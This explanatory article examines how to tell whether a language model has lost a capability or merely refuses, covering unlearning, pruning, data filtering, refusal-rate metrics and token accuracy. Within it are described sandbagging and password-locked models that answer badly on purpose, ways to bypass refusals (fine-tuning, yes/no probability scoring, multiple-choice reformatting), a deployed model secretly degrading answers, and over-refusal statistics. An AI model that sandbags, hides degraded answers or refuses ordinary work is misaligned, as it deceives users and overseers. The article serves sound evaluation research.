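# Measuring whether a language model has lost a capability or only refuses to use it

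## What it means to restrict a capability

A capability restriction is any change that aims to leave a language model unable to do a chosen task while keeping its other abilities. A developer may want to remove a skill because it is dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or because it is harmless but outside what a given customer should have. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that needs a model for medical diagnosis and wants its ability to write code strictly limited. Checking whether a restriction worked is difficult because a model that has lost a skill and a model that only declines to use it can give exactly the same reply.

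Suppose a developer has a general-purpose model and wants a version that cannot program but can still summarize a novel or explain photosynthesis. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) chose programming for their work on removing abilities because it is common and powerful, good datasets of code exist, and removing it in a research setting carries little risk.

### How a model builds an answer

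A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This probability distribution is usually written $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, where $x$ is the text so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set.

To produce an answer, the software around the model picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is therefore a product over steps:

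$$p_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The first few tokens of a reply strongly affect what follows. If a user asks a model for a Python function that adds two numbers, the reply might open with "def" (the word that begins a function in Python) or with "Sorry". A change to the weights could move nearly all the probability at this first step from "def" to "Sorry", so that users who ask for code almost always get an apology. But the probabilities of the tokens after "def add(a, b):" might barely change, in which case a user who got the model to start with that line would still receive a working function.

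A language model gets most of its capabilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving the model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as making them usable. The kinds of restriction described below differ largely in which stage they affect.

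### Three states that look alike

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define a capability informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A model can have an ability it never shows, so the definition needs the addition "whether or not the model uses it". Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that capability evaluation became a field of its own while nobody had examined what it means to say that a model is able to do something. The definition also leaves open what belongs to a given type of task. Before anyone can measure whether a model can program, for example, a developer has to decide whether writing out a sorting procedure in plain English counts as programming, and whether repairing a spreadsheet formula does.

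Suppose a model has been restricted from writing programs, and a user asks it for a function that sorts a list but doesn't get one that works. One explanation is that the model cannot write programs, because its weights no longer support doing so or never did. In that case, rewording the request will not help.

A second explanation is that the model can do the task but declines. A refusal is a reply that turns a request down. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, also counting replies that fail to carry out an instruction in full, and separates refusals over what a model cannot do from refusals over what it should not do. The narrower sense is better for telling the states apart, because writing a faulty program is different from declining to write one.

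The third possibility is that the model can program but answers badly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations, but a model can answer badly without anything like intent, because developers can train it to. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model whenever a secret password was missing from the prompt. Without the password, such a model would write clumsy, broken code, with no sign that it could do better.

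The reason a model gives for refusing does not establish whether it has the capability. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason they give: none, a lack of capability, the developer's policy, or the wrongness of the request. A model generates a claim such as "I am not able to write code" token by token, like any other text. Li and colleagues note that what a model says it will do often differs from what it then does. Some replies declare a refusal and then complete the task, so they classify each reply by whether it delivers what the user asked for. Developers can also train a model to claim ignorance. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes methods that teach a model to reply "I don't know" to chosen questions whose answers it learned in training. Conversely, a model that never learned to program but has had refusal training could cite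 a policy when declining a programming task it could not have done.

Looking inside the model may not separate the cases cleanly either. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals caused by missing knowledge with those caused by safety training. It concludes that both rest on a shared commitment to refuse, which then takes a different form for each type of refusal. If that is right, a detector tuned to the shared part would respond to both types.

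Inability and deliberately bad answers are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both produce wrong output without a refusal. On a four-option multiple-choice quiz about code, a model that cannot program should get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness* uses the principle from clinical neuropsychology that a score significantly below chance points to access to the correct answers, since avoiding them so reliably takes knowledge. But a model that imitates a weaker programmer would score at that programmer's level, so its score would not reveal that it was answering badly on purpose.

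Real models also fall between losing a capability and only refusing to use it. An edit may destroy a model's ability to use one programming language, weaken its ability in another, and also make it tend to apologize and refuse.

### The kinds of restriction

Refusal training is part of post-training. Developers show the model requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it reliably refuses when asked to write a program. This training targets the model's behavior by changing which replies are likely. Roland and colleagues group refusal training with filters that screen a model's output, because both restrict output but leave the underlying capability intact.

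Some refusals are designed to be lifted. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a chatbot provider that sells features such as math or coding separately. An adapter, a small set of additional weights, makes the model refuse coding requests from customers who have not paid, and the provider leaves it off for those who have. Password-locked models do something similar with a secret string in the prompt. These schemes also target behavior, because the model must keep the ability for users who have access. By contrast, in the Tiered Language Models that El Feghali and colleagues propose, a key rearranges some of the weights, and the version without the key is supposed to lack the private capability.

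Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge or skills. To remove coding ability, for example, one common technique reverses the usual training objective on code, so that the model assigns lower probability to the tokens of real programs. Another disrupts the model's internal activity whenever it processes code.

Researchers disagree about whether restricting a capability counts as "unlearning". *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) says that machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of a target while preserving other capabilities, a description broad enough to include removing a skill. Yoon and colleagues use a stricter definition. A method unlearns $F$, a precisely specified part of the training data $D$, only if the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on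 $D$ without $F$. They would use other names for methods that lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble internal representations, overwrite facts or induce refusals.

The strict and loose senses set different goals for removing programming skill. Let $F$ be every document that contains code. A model retrained without $F$ might still work out a simple procedure from the mathematics and logic in the rest of its training text. If so, the unlearned model should be able to do the same under the strict definition, and a model that fails every such question does not meet it. A developer who wants the skill gone would be pleased with that failure. Work on removing skills mostly follows the loose sense, but the objection of Yoon and colleagues still matters to anyone reading results, because a method called "unlearning" may have only blocked an output.

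Other methods act on individual neurons, the small computing units whose outputs the weights combine. Pochinkov and Schoots prune them. For each neuron $n$ they compare how important it is on the material to be forgotten with how important it is on the material to be kept:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

Importance can be the neuron's average absolute activation on that material, and $\epsilon$ appears to be there to keep the denominator from reaching zero. Neurons that activate strongly on code and weakly on everything else get high scores, and the method sets their activations to zero. Wang and colleagues' system, SECNEURON, encrypts such neurons instead, so that a user with the right key can restore them. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose another reversible limit,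 which reduces the internal computation available to a given request. All of these methods aim to limit what the model can do, but in the reversible ones the skill still exists in some form and the developer removes access to it.

In data filtering, the developer removes material on a subject before training so that the model never learns from it. The developer can remove whole documents or, as Rathi and Radford prefer, single tokens within a document. They prefer tokens because models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short French passages inside English documents. Similarly, a tutorial on gardening websites that includes six lines of code poses a problem for someone trying to filter out programming. Data filtering is the most direct way to target ability, but it is expensive because each combination of permitted skills needs its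 own training run.

Removable modules also aim to remove the ability itself, but without that drawback. During pretraining, the developer directs most of what the model learns from code into a separate part of the network and later deletes or disconnects that part, as in the GRAM method of Roland and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between behavior and ability when they separate limiting a task from limiting the capability behind it. They define the capability as the model's performance at generating the next tokens of the task. Under this definition, an evaluator could ignore refusals and directly measure how well the model predicts code.

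### Why the difference matters

Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let users send prompts. Others release the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot undo the release. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

Proud and Fram (2026) explain in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker with the weights can strip refusal training with a small fine-tuning run or a single edit to the model's internals, because the underlying capability is still in the weights. In the programming example, a short run on requests answered with code would only have to move probability from "Sorry" back to "def", without teaching the model anything about programming. A model that had never seen code would have to learn the syntax, the standard libraries and a good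 deal of programming practice, and someone would have to supply the data and pay for the computation.

Unlearning falls between removing a capability and training a model to refuse to use it, and it is closer to refusal than its name suggests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the term "tamper resistance" for how hard it is to recover a suppressed capability by fine-tuning. They describe existing methods that act after training as often brittle in this respect, and data filtering as much more durable. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because models are not organized in a way that lets anyone remove a single capability after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering, recommends filtering as one component of managing the risks of open-weight models.

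The distinction also matters to users who only send prompts. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, work because the model still has the capability it refuses to use. Wang and colleagues observe that a model that cannot generate code could not produce malicious code, no matter how it was prompted.

No restriction on released weights is permanent, since an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. Proud and Fram therefore set the practical goal as raising the cost of recovery as far as possible without destroying useful neighboring skills. Leaving aside a detail about numerical precision, they write the requirement as two conditions on the edited weights $\theta$:

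$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a,\, f} M_f(a(\theta)) \le \tau$$

The first condition limits the damage to abilities the model should keep. In the second, $M_f$ is the score on the forbidden task when the evaluator poses it in format $f$, and $a$ ranges over the attacks that a given budget allows. The maximum makes this a demanding standard, because the model's score has to stay below $\tau$ for every format and every attack within the budget. A model that merely refuses to program can meet it if the only format is a plain request and no attack changes the weights, but fails once the budget covers a short fine-tuning run.

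## What a refusal rate measures and what it misses

The simplest check on a restriction is to ask the model for the thing it should no longer do and count how often it declines. Suppose an evaluator sends $N$ requests and records $r_i = 1$ if reply $i$ is a refusal and $r_i = 0$ otherwise. The refusal rate is then

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

A refusal rate describes how a model responds to a particular set of requests, worded in a particular way. It is at best indirect evidence of what the model is able to do. It is also a less reliable measure of behavior than it looks, because a person or a program has to judge whether each reply is a refusal.

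### How evaluators count refusals

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so evaluators usually count refusals automatically. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used three automatic measures on open chat models, and newer studies still rely on similar ones.

The crudest way to measure a refusal rate is a keyword search. One such list has twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and a reply counts as a refusal if it contains any of them. This method is fast, and anyone can reproduce it. But it would count "I cannot recommend this library highly enough, here is the code" as a refusal, and it would miss "Let's talk about something else."

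A second model can also classify the reply. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to detect harmful content, to label each reply safe or unsafe. They kept this label separate from the keyword score because the two can disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model offered to help but then explained that the Earth is round, so its reply contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. Another model first declined to assist with illegal activities and then outlined what the user had asked for. The keyword search counted that reply as a refusal, but Llama Guard labeled it unsafe.

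A harm detector would not help with the programming example, because a working sorting function and an apology are both harmless. The evaluator would need a judge model instructed instead to report whether the reply declined the request.

It is also possible to skip the reply altogether. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model opens its refusals with a small set of characteristic phrases. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of tokens that begin those phrases, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ as the first token of its reply. Then

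$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The second quantity is the log-odds of a refusal. It is zero when a refusal opening is as likely as everything else combined, about 2.2 when $P_{\text{refusal}}$ is 0.9, and about 6.9 when it is 0.999, so it spreads out probabilities bunched near one. Computing it takes one run of the model, while generating a full reply in the paper's experiments could take 512. The paper uses it as a quick stand-in for generating and checking the whole reply, which it describes as more accurate.

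The shortcut depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{R}$. For Google's Gemma models, the set contained only the token "I", which begins "I cannot" but also "I would be happy to". The metric also covers only the first token of the reply. In the example of the model that apologizes instead of writing "def", it would capture the shift of probability to "Sorry" but nothing about the tokens that would have followed "def".

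Replies can also vary from run to run because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put each question to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ten times. They sorted the questions by whether the model refused zero times, one to five times, or six to ten times. An evaluator who asked each question only once would have missed that the model refused questions in the middle group on some runs but not others.

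### How large the errors are

A keyword counter can miss refusals and can raise false alarms. If the true refusal rate is $r$, the counter misses a share $m$ of the refusals, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other replies, then the rate it reports will be about

$$\hat{r} \approx (1 - m)\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

If $m$ and $f$ were the same for every model, the reported rates would be inaccurate but would still rank the models correctly. Measurements in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) suggest that they are not the same. Wolf and colleagues trained many variants of a model to behave consistently when a prompt is split into tokens in unusual ways. They detected refusals by looking for fixed phrases in the first 200 characters of each reply. On prompts with eight characters substituted, this method missed between 7% and 30.5%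 of refusals, depending on the variant.

Suppose two variants each refuse 80 of 100 requests. A matcher that has no false alarms but misses 7% of one variant's refusals and 30.5% of the other's would give refusal rates of 74% and 56%. The usual standard error for 100 requests, $\sqrt{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})/100}$, is four or five percentage points here, so an evaluator could easily take the gap for a real difference between the models. Wolf and colleagues found the most misses where the reported refusal rate was lowest, so some of the low rates were partly due to the matcher. They therefore trusted the ordering of their variants more than the sizes of the gaps.

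The variants came from one project and differed in how they had been trained. Restricting a capability also changes the model and may alter how it words its refusals as well as how often it refuses. Comparing refusal rates before and after the restriction therefore assumes that the matcher works equally well on both versions, which somebody has to check by hand. Wolf and colleagues checked only five flagged replies by hand for false alarms, found that all five were real refusals, and did not otherwise measure the false-alarm rate.

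Judge models make mistakes too. Wolf and colleagues labeled 56 replies that a later version of Llama Guard had marked unsafe. They found that 39 complied with a harmful request, 9 were off topic, 7 were refusals and 1 was garbled. One person did the labeling, and the replies predate a correction to the test setup. The choice of judge can also change the result substantially. For one variant under attack, the share of harmful replies was 32.5% according to Llama Guard and 13% according to a second judge.

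Some studies infer the refusal rate from how often a model fails a task. He and colleagues, who built the feature-locking scheme LOCKET, compute the refusal rate in one comparison as 100 minus the model's percentage score on the task. One of their models, DeepSeek-7B-Math, scores 40% on a set of hard math problems before they lock anything. The formula would give this unrestricted model a refusal rate of 60%, even though it may have attempted every problem. It also gives 100% to any model that scores zero, whether the model declines or writes nonsense. LOCKET trains the model to refuse, so its zeros probably are refusals, but the score alone cannot confirm this.

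### Models that refuse and still know the answer

Even a perfect count of refusals can be badly misleading about a model's ability. To test this, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse questions about capitals and the locations of cities. The training also included a decoy, a plausible but wrong place name that the model was supposed to give if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?", so the restriction would have seemed complete from the refusal rate alone.

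Proud and Fram then changed the form of the question, without any further training. They had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, propose candidate answers, for instance Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. For each candidate $c$ they asked the restricted model whether $c$ was the capital of the country in question, with the instruction to answer yes or no. They ignored whatever the model would have written and compared two probabilities:

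$$\text{score}(c) = \log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid q, c) - \log p_\theta(\text{No} \mid q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question, and the candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. When the true answer was among the candidates, the restricted models chose it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B. So training that raised the refusal rate to 100% lowered accuracy on this recognition test by about five percentage points.

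The condition "when the true answer was among the candidates" matters because the restricted models did worse without it. Over all 159 facts, including those where the small model never proposed the right place, their choices were correct 83.7% of the time. The small model's own most common answer was correct 85.2% of the time, so someone who wanted to know the capitals would have done slightly better to ask the small model alone. Proud and Fram also note that they had looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the experiment.

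I think these caveats weigh more heavily against the method as an attack than against the conclusion about knowledge.

The scores use only the restricted model's own probabilities, with no information about which answer the small model favored. A model that had lost the facts would have little basis for preferring Ottawa to Toronto, and if it picked at random from three names, it would be right about a third of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the restricted models could still produce the answers unprompted, which is harder than recognizing them.

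Epifantsev and colleagues found a similar split on a much larger set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made a second version of each question by deleting the four options and rewording where necessary, then gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both models were ordinary assistants that had undergone refusal training but no unlearning.

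The models refused a substantial number of the questions when the answer options were left out, but almost none when they were included. With the options, the most probable next token was nearly always A, B, C or D, even for questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended runs. The models were about as accurate on the questions they had refused as on those they had never refused, and in several subject areas at least as accurate. The correlation between refusing a question without the options and answering it correctly with them was not statistically significant. Qwen refused far fewer questions than Llama, so its results provide less evidence.

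Epifantsev and colleagues trace the effect partly to the instruction to answer with a letter. They estimated what each model would predict if its computation stopped at successive layers. In the open-ended version, the probability of starting with a refusal rose gradually across the layers. In the multiple-choice version, the model's prediction settled on a letter within a few middle layers and the refusal never formed. When they disabled ten of the components in Llama that push toward a letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of starting with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The change was modest, but disabling randomly chosen components from the same layers had almost no effect.

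A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the question format. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice version would have concluded that these models hardly refuse, while one who used only the open-ended version might have concluded that the models lacked knowledge they had.

### Models that fail without refusing

The opposite error occurs when a model has lost a skill but still attempts the task. Losing the ability to program does not by itself make a model refuse, and a model that has not been trained to decline may well begin with "def" and write faulty code. Proud and Fram saw this in models they had edited to remove the programming language Perl. The models produced recognizable Perl that did not run, or output that was cut short or empty. A keyword search would score all of these replies as non-refusals, the same score it would give working programs.

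Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishable Deletion* that many unlearning methods lower the probability of particular answer tokens without controlling where that probability goes. The probabilities at each step must add up to one, so other tokens gain whatever the right token loses. If training does not steer that gain toward a sensible alternative, the model is likely to produce gibberish or a confident falsehood.

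Researchers measured the damage done by unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about invented authors. A judge model rated the replies to questions about the forgotten facts for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.1. After RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the material to be forgotten, it scored 0.26.

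Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, observed something similar after zeroing a very small share of a model's weights, chosen for their role in harmful replies. If the model could still refuse, it tended to do so. If they had also disabled its refusals, it often wrote incoherent text. A refusal count would treat these outcomes as opposites, although the model failed to give a usable harmful answer in both. Orgad and colleagues therefore used a judge that scores replies for specificity and relevance as well as willingness, so a reply that merely doesn't refuse gets a low score. Fine-tuning largely restored the harmful replies in their tests, so the incoherent output did not prove that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

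### A deployed restriction without refusals

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that, by design, would not have shown up in a refusal count. The restriction covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that run pretraining or designing specialized chips. Anthropic described it in the system card, the document that accompanies a release. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the original wording of 9 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

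Fable 5 openly handed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less powerful model. For frontier model development, it would keep answering, but less effectively, and the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The methods Anthropic listed were changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

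Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports their view that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that they also worried academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model. A researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not have known whether Fable 5 was bad at the subject or a safeguard had made the answer worse.

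Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this the wrong tradeoff and apologized.

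The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard as a classifier that detects such requests. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and the user gets a notice. Developers using the API get no automatic fallback by default, and their flagged requests return a reason for the refusal.

Refusals are hard to count even in the visible version. In the apps, the user receives an ordinary answer from Opus 4.8, and a keyword search of that answer would find no refusal. Through the programming interface, the same request would count as a refusal if the evaluator records the returned reason rather than only searching the text. The underlying model hasn't lost a capability in either case. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to a small number of vetted partners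 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

### When a refusal rate is the right measure

A refusal rate is still a reasonable summary of how often a chatbot turns users away, especially when the refusals are needless. Wolf and colleagues gave their variants 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. The original model refused 6.5% of them, while a variant trained only on harmful prompts refused 61%. That variant also refused 46.5% of a set of ordinary instructions. These refusals would have made it nearly unusable as an assistant, but a test of how well it predicts hazardous text would not have revealed them.

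A clear refusal is also better for the user than a garbled answer. Someone who reads "I can't help with code" can go elsewhere, but someone who gets a plausible script with a broken loop may run it. He et al. built LOCKET around this preference. It gives the user a fixed reply about not being authorized to use the capabilities the problem requires, rather than a useless answer. Fixed replies are also much easier to count than refusals the model words itself.

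Yang and colleagues try to get both deletion and a usable reply. Their method relies on a quantity called free energy, which they compute from the raw scores $z_v$ that the model gives to each token $v$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} e^{z_v / T}$$

$T$ is a constant that sets the scale. Low energy means that the model gives some tokens high scores, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that it has an answer ready. They train the model to have high energy on the material it should forget and low energy on the rest. When a reply's energy exceeds a threshold, the system replaces it with a template refusal. On the TOFU test, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's quality score from 6.1 to 8.7. Some of that gain presumably reflects well-written templates. The system would substitute the same templates whether or not the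 training had erased anything, so Yang and colleagues measure erasure separately, partly from the probability that the model still gives to paraphrases of the answers it was trained to forget.

Refusal rates are more useful when users can only send prompts, as with LOCKET's customers. The provider then mainly needs to know whether the model keeps refusing when a customer tries to get around the refusal. In tests by He and colleagues, the most effective automated attack got past a password-locked version of DeepSeek-7B-Math on 95% of math prompts, compared with 5% for LOCKET. They counted an attack as successful when the reply contained no refusal keyword such as "sorry" or "unable". A garbled reply would count as a success for the attacker, and a reply that apologized and then solved the problem would count as a failure. Such errors probably don't explain the gap between 95% and 5%, but the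 true rate for LOCKET could be higher or lower than 5%.

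## How token-level prediction accuracy is computed

Token accuracy measures how well a model predicts existing text. To test whether a model can program, an evaluator takes source files written by people and checks, at each point in each file, whether the model's most probable next token is the one the programmer wrote. The model doesn't write a reply, so nobody has to judge whether it refused.

### From a test file to a percentage

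The test files should be held out from training, because a model could score highly on files it has memorized. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on passages of its training data that earlier work had flagged as fairly easy to extract. The model correctly predicted 92% of the tokens in those passages, compared with 33% in text it had not trained on. Some of that gap probably reflects the choice of passages, since repetitive text is easier both to memorize and to predict. Code is hard to hold out because programmers copy it freely, so a file that is new to the model may contain functions that appear many times in its training data.

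The evaluator's software splits each file into tokens and runs the model over them. At each position, the model receives the file's actual text up to that point, and the token to which it assigns the highest probability is its top-1 prediction. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the next token in the file.

Suppose a test file contains only this function:

```
def add(a, b):
    return a + b
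```

Assume that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces twelve of them and treats the line break and the indentation as one. Nothing comes before "def", so the evaluator scores the other eleven. The predictions and probabilities here are invented:

| True next token | Top prediction | Probability of the true token | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | `main` | 0.01 | no |
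| `(` | `(` | 0.90 | yes |
| `a` | `self` | 0.20 | no |
| `,` | `,` | 0.95 | yes |
| `b` | `b` | 0.90 | yes |
| `):` | `):` | 0.90 | yes |
| line break and indent | line break and indent | 0.95 | yes |
| `return` | `"""` | 0.40 | no |
| `a` | `a` | 0.95 | yes |
| `+` | `+` | 0.90 | yes |
| `b` | `b` | 0.98 | yes |

Eight of eleven predictions are correct, so the token accuracy is 73%. None of the three misses is a programming mistake. Nothing before the name "add" indicates what the function will do, and the three predicted quotation marks would have opened a comment describing the function, which is good practice. Even an excellent programmer would score well below 100% on this test.

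For a test set $D$ in which document $d$ has tokens $x^d_1, \dots, x^d_{T_d}$, the calculation is

$$\text{Token accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{d \in D} \sum_{t=2}^{T_d} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{v}\, p_\theta(v \mid x^d_1, \dots, x^d_{t-1}) = x^d_t\right]}{\sum_{d \in D} (T_d - 1)}$$

Here $v$ ranges over the vocabulary, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the top prediction matches the true token and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues define the same measure as correctly predicted tokens divided by total tokens.

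The model always continues from the true text, even after a wrong prediction. In the example, it predicted "self" where the file has "a", but the evaluator gave it "a" for the next prediction. A model writing the function by itself would continue from "self" and end up with a different function. Researchers call this use of the true text teacher forcing. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses it to avoid the randomness of generated text and to compare models token by token. It is also fast, because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, which are all known in advance, so one run of the model yields the predictions for a whole passage.

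### Why refusal habits interfere less

Refusal training acts mainly at the start of a reply, but a source file contains no request or reply. After "def add(a, b):" and a line break, "Sorry" is a very unlikely continuation of a Python file, even for a model that refuses requests for code. If the model did predict "Sorry" there, it would get one token wrong, and the evaluator would supply the true token before the next prediction. In a refusal count, the same prediction would cause the whole request to be scored as a refusal.

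Refusals can still lower the score if the test text looks like a conversation. Many datasets pair a question with an answer, and an evaluator may wrap each pair in the markers that a chat model uses to separate the user's turn from its own. The first token of the answer then falls where the model has been trained to begin a refusal. If a refusal displaces only that token, accuracy falls by half a percentage point on a 200-token answer, but by 50 points on a two-token answer, such as the name of a drug. A strong tendency to refuse may also affect several tokens in a row, until the model has seen enough of the answer to make an apology an unlikely continuation.

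Plain text without chat markers avoids most of this. The evaluator can also choose which tokens to score. Lee, Kim and Jo count only the tokens that state the fact in question, because a model can predict common template phrases without knowing the fact. For an author's birthplace, that would mean scoring the name of the city but not "The author was born in". Scoring only these tokens also keeps a refusal at the start of the answer out of the score, provided the model is no longer inclined to refuse when it reaches the city's name.

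### From pruned neurons to encrypted ones

Jang and colleagues used this calculation to check whether a model had forgotten particular passages. They called it memorization accuracy and credited it to Tirumala and colleagues, who had used it to study how large models learn. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it under the same name, alongside measures based on the probability of the next token.

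Pochinkov and Schoots applied the measure to a whole skill, coding. They pruned their models in 50 steps, each time removing 2% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers and then recalculating which of the remaining neurons mattered for code. At each step they measured top-1 accuracy on GitHub code in various programming languages and on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had removed the documents labeled as coming from GitHub.

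The second collection is essential because a drop in code accuracy could also mean that the pruning had damaged the whole model. The largest model tested from OPT, Meta's family of open models, has 6.7 billion parameters. Its code accuracy had fallen by about 80% by the time its general accuracy had fallen by 20%. Pruning that lowered general accuracy by only 5% lowered code accuracy by about 35%. The pruning was therefore selective, but a large cut in code accuracy came with a noticeable loss on general text.

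Each of their scores is based on about 100,000 predictions. If these were independent, a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, and a test set of many short extracts is better than one with a few long files. They caution that their method only works for a capability that a dataset neatly captures. The measurement has the same limit. A score on GitHub files measures how well the model predicts those files, but not other parts of programming, such as explaining a bug to a beginner.

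SECNEURON, the encryption system of Wang and colleagues, also measures a neuron's importance by its average activation, but where Pochinkov and Schoots divide importance on one dataset by importance on another, it subtracts:

$$S(t, n) = I(t, n) - \lambda \max_{t' \neq t} I(t', n)$$

$I(t,n)$ is the importance of neuron $n$ for task $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the system penalizes a neuron for being useful to another task. For each task, SECNEURON selects the highest-scoring neurons until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total. It then encrypts the model's neurons in groups, each with its own key. Neurons shared by several tasks form separate groups, which a user can unlock with permission for any one of those tasks. Before the model runs, the software removes any neurons that are still locked. A hospital with permission for medical text but not for code would run a pruned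 model, and that model's token accuracy on code measures how much coding ability the pruning removed.

Wang and colleagues tested OPT and Galactica, another Meta family, at 6.7 and 30 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma-2 at 9 and 27 billion. Each text task corresponds to one dataset:

| Task | Test text |
|---|---|
| Code | Source files from GitHub |
| Health | Biomedical questions and answers |
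| Email | Messages from the Enron company |
| Story | TinyStories, a set of simple short stories |
| Math | A physics dataset |
| Arxiv | Scientific papers |

They also tested an image classifier on four groups of pictures, measuring accuracy over images instead of tokens. The task names in the table can be misleading, since the "Math" score measures how well a model predicts text about physics. The health data is in question-and-answer form, which can allow refusals to affect the score again. That probably mattered little for OPT and Galactica, which are plain pretrained models with essentially no refusal training. For the same reason, a refusal rate would have revealed almost nothing about them.

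Wang and colleagues favor token accuracy because a model that cannot predict the right tokens shows "a more fundamental incapacitation than simply outputting a refusal message". A model that only refuses can usually continue a function once someone supplies the first line. If the right tokens have become improbable even when the model is given the true preceding text, a cleverly worded request is much less likely to elicit them. One could test the argument by scoring a model on the same source files before and after refusal training. The two scores should be nearly equal, even if the refusal rate rose from zero to 100%.

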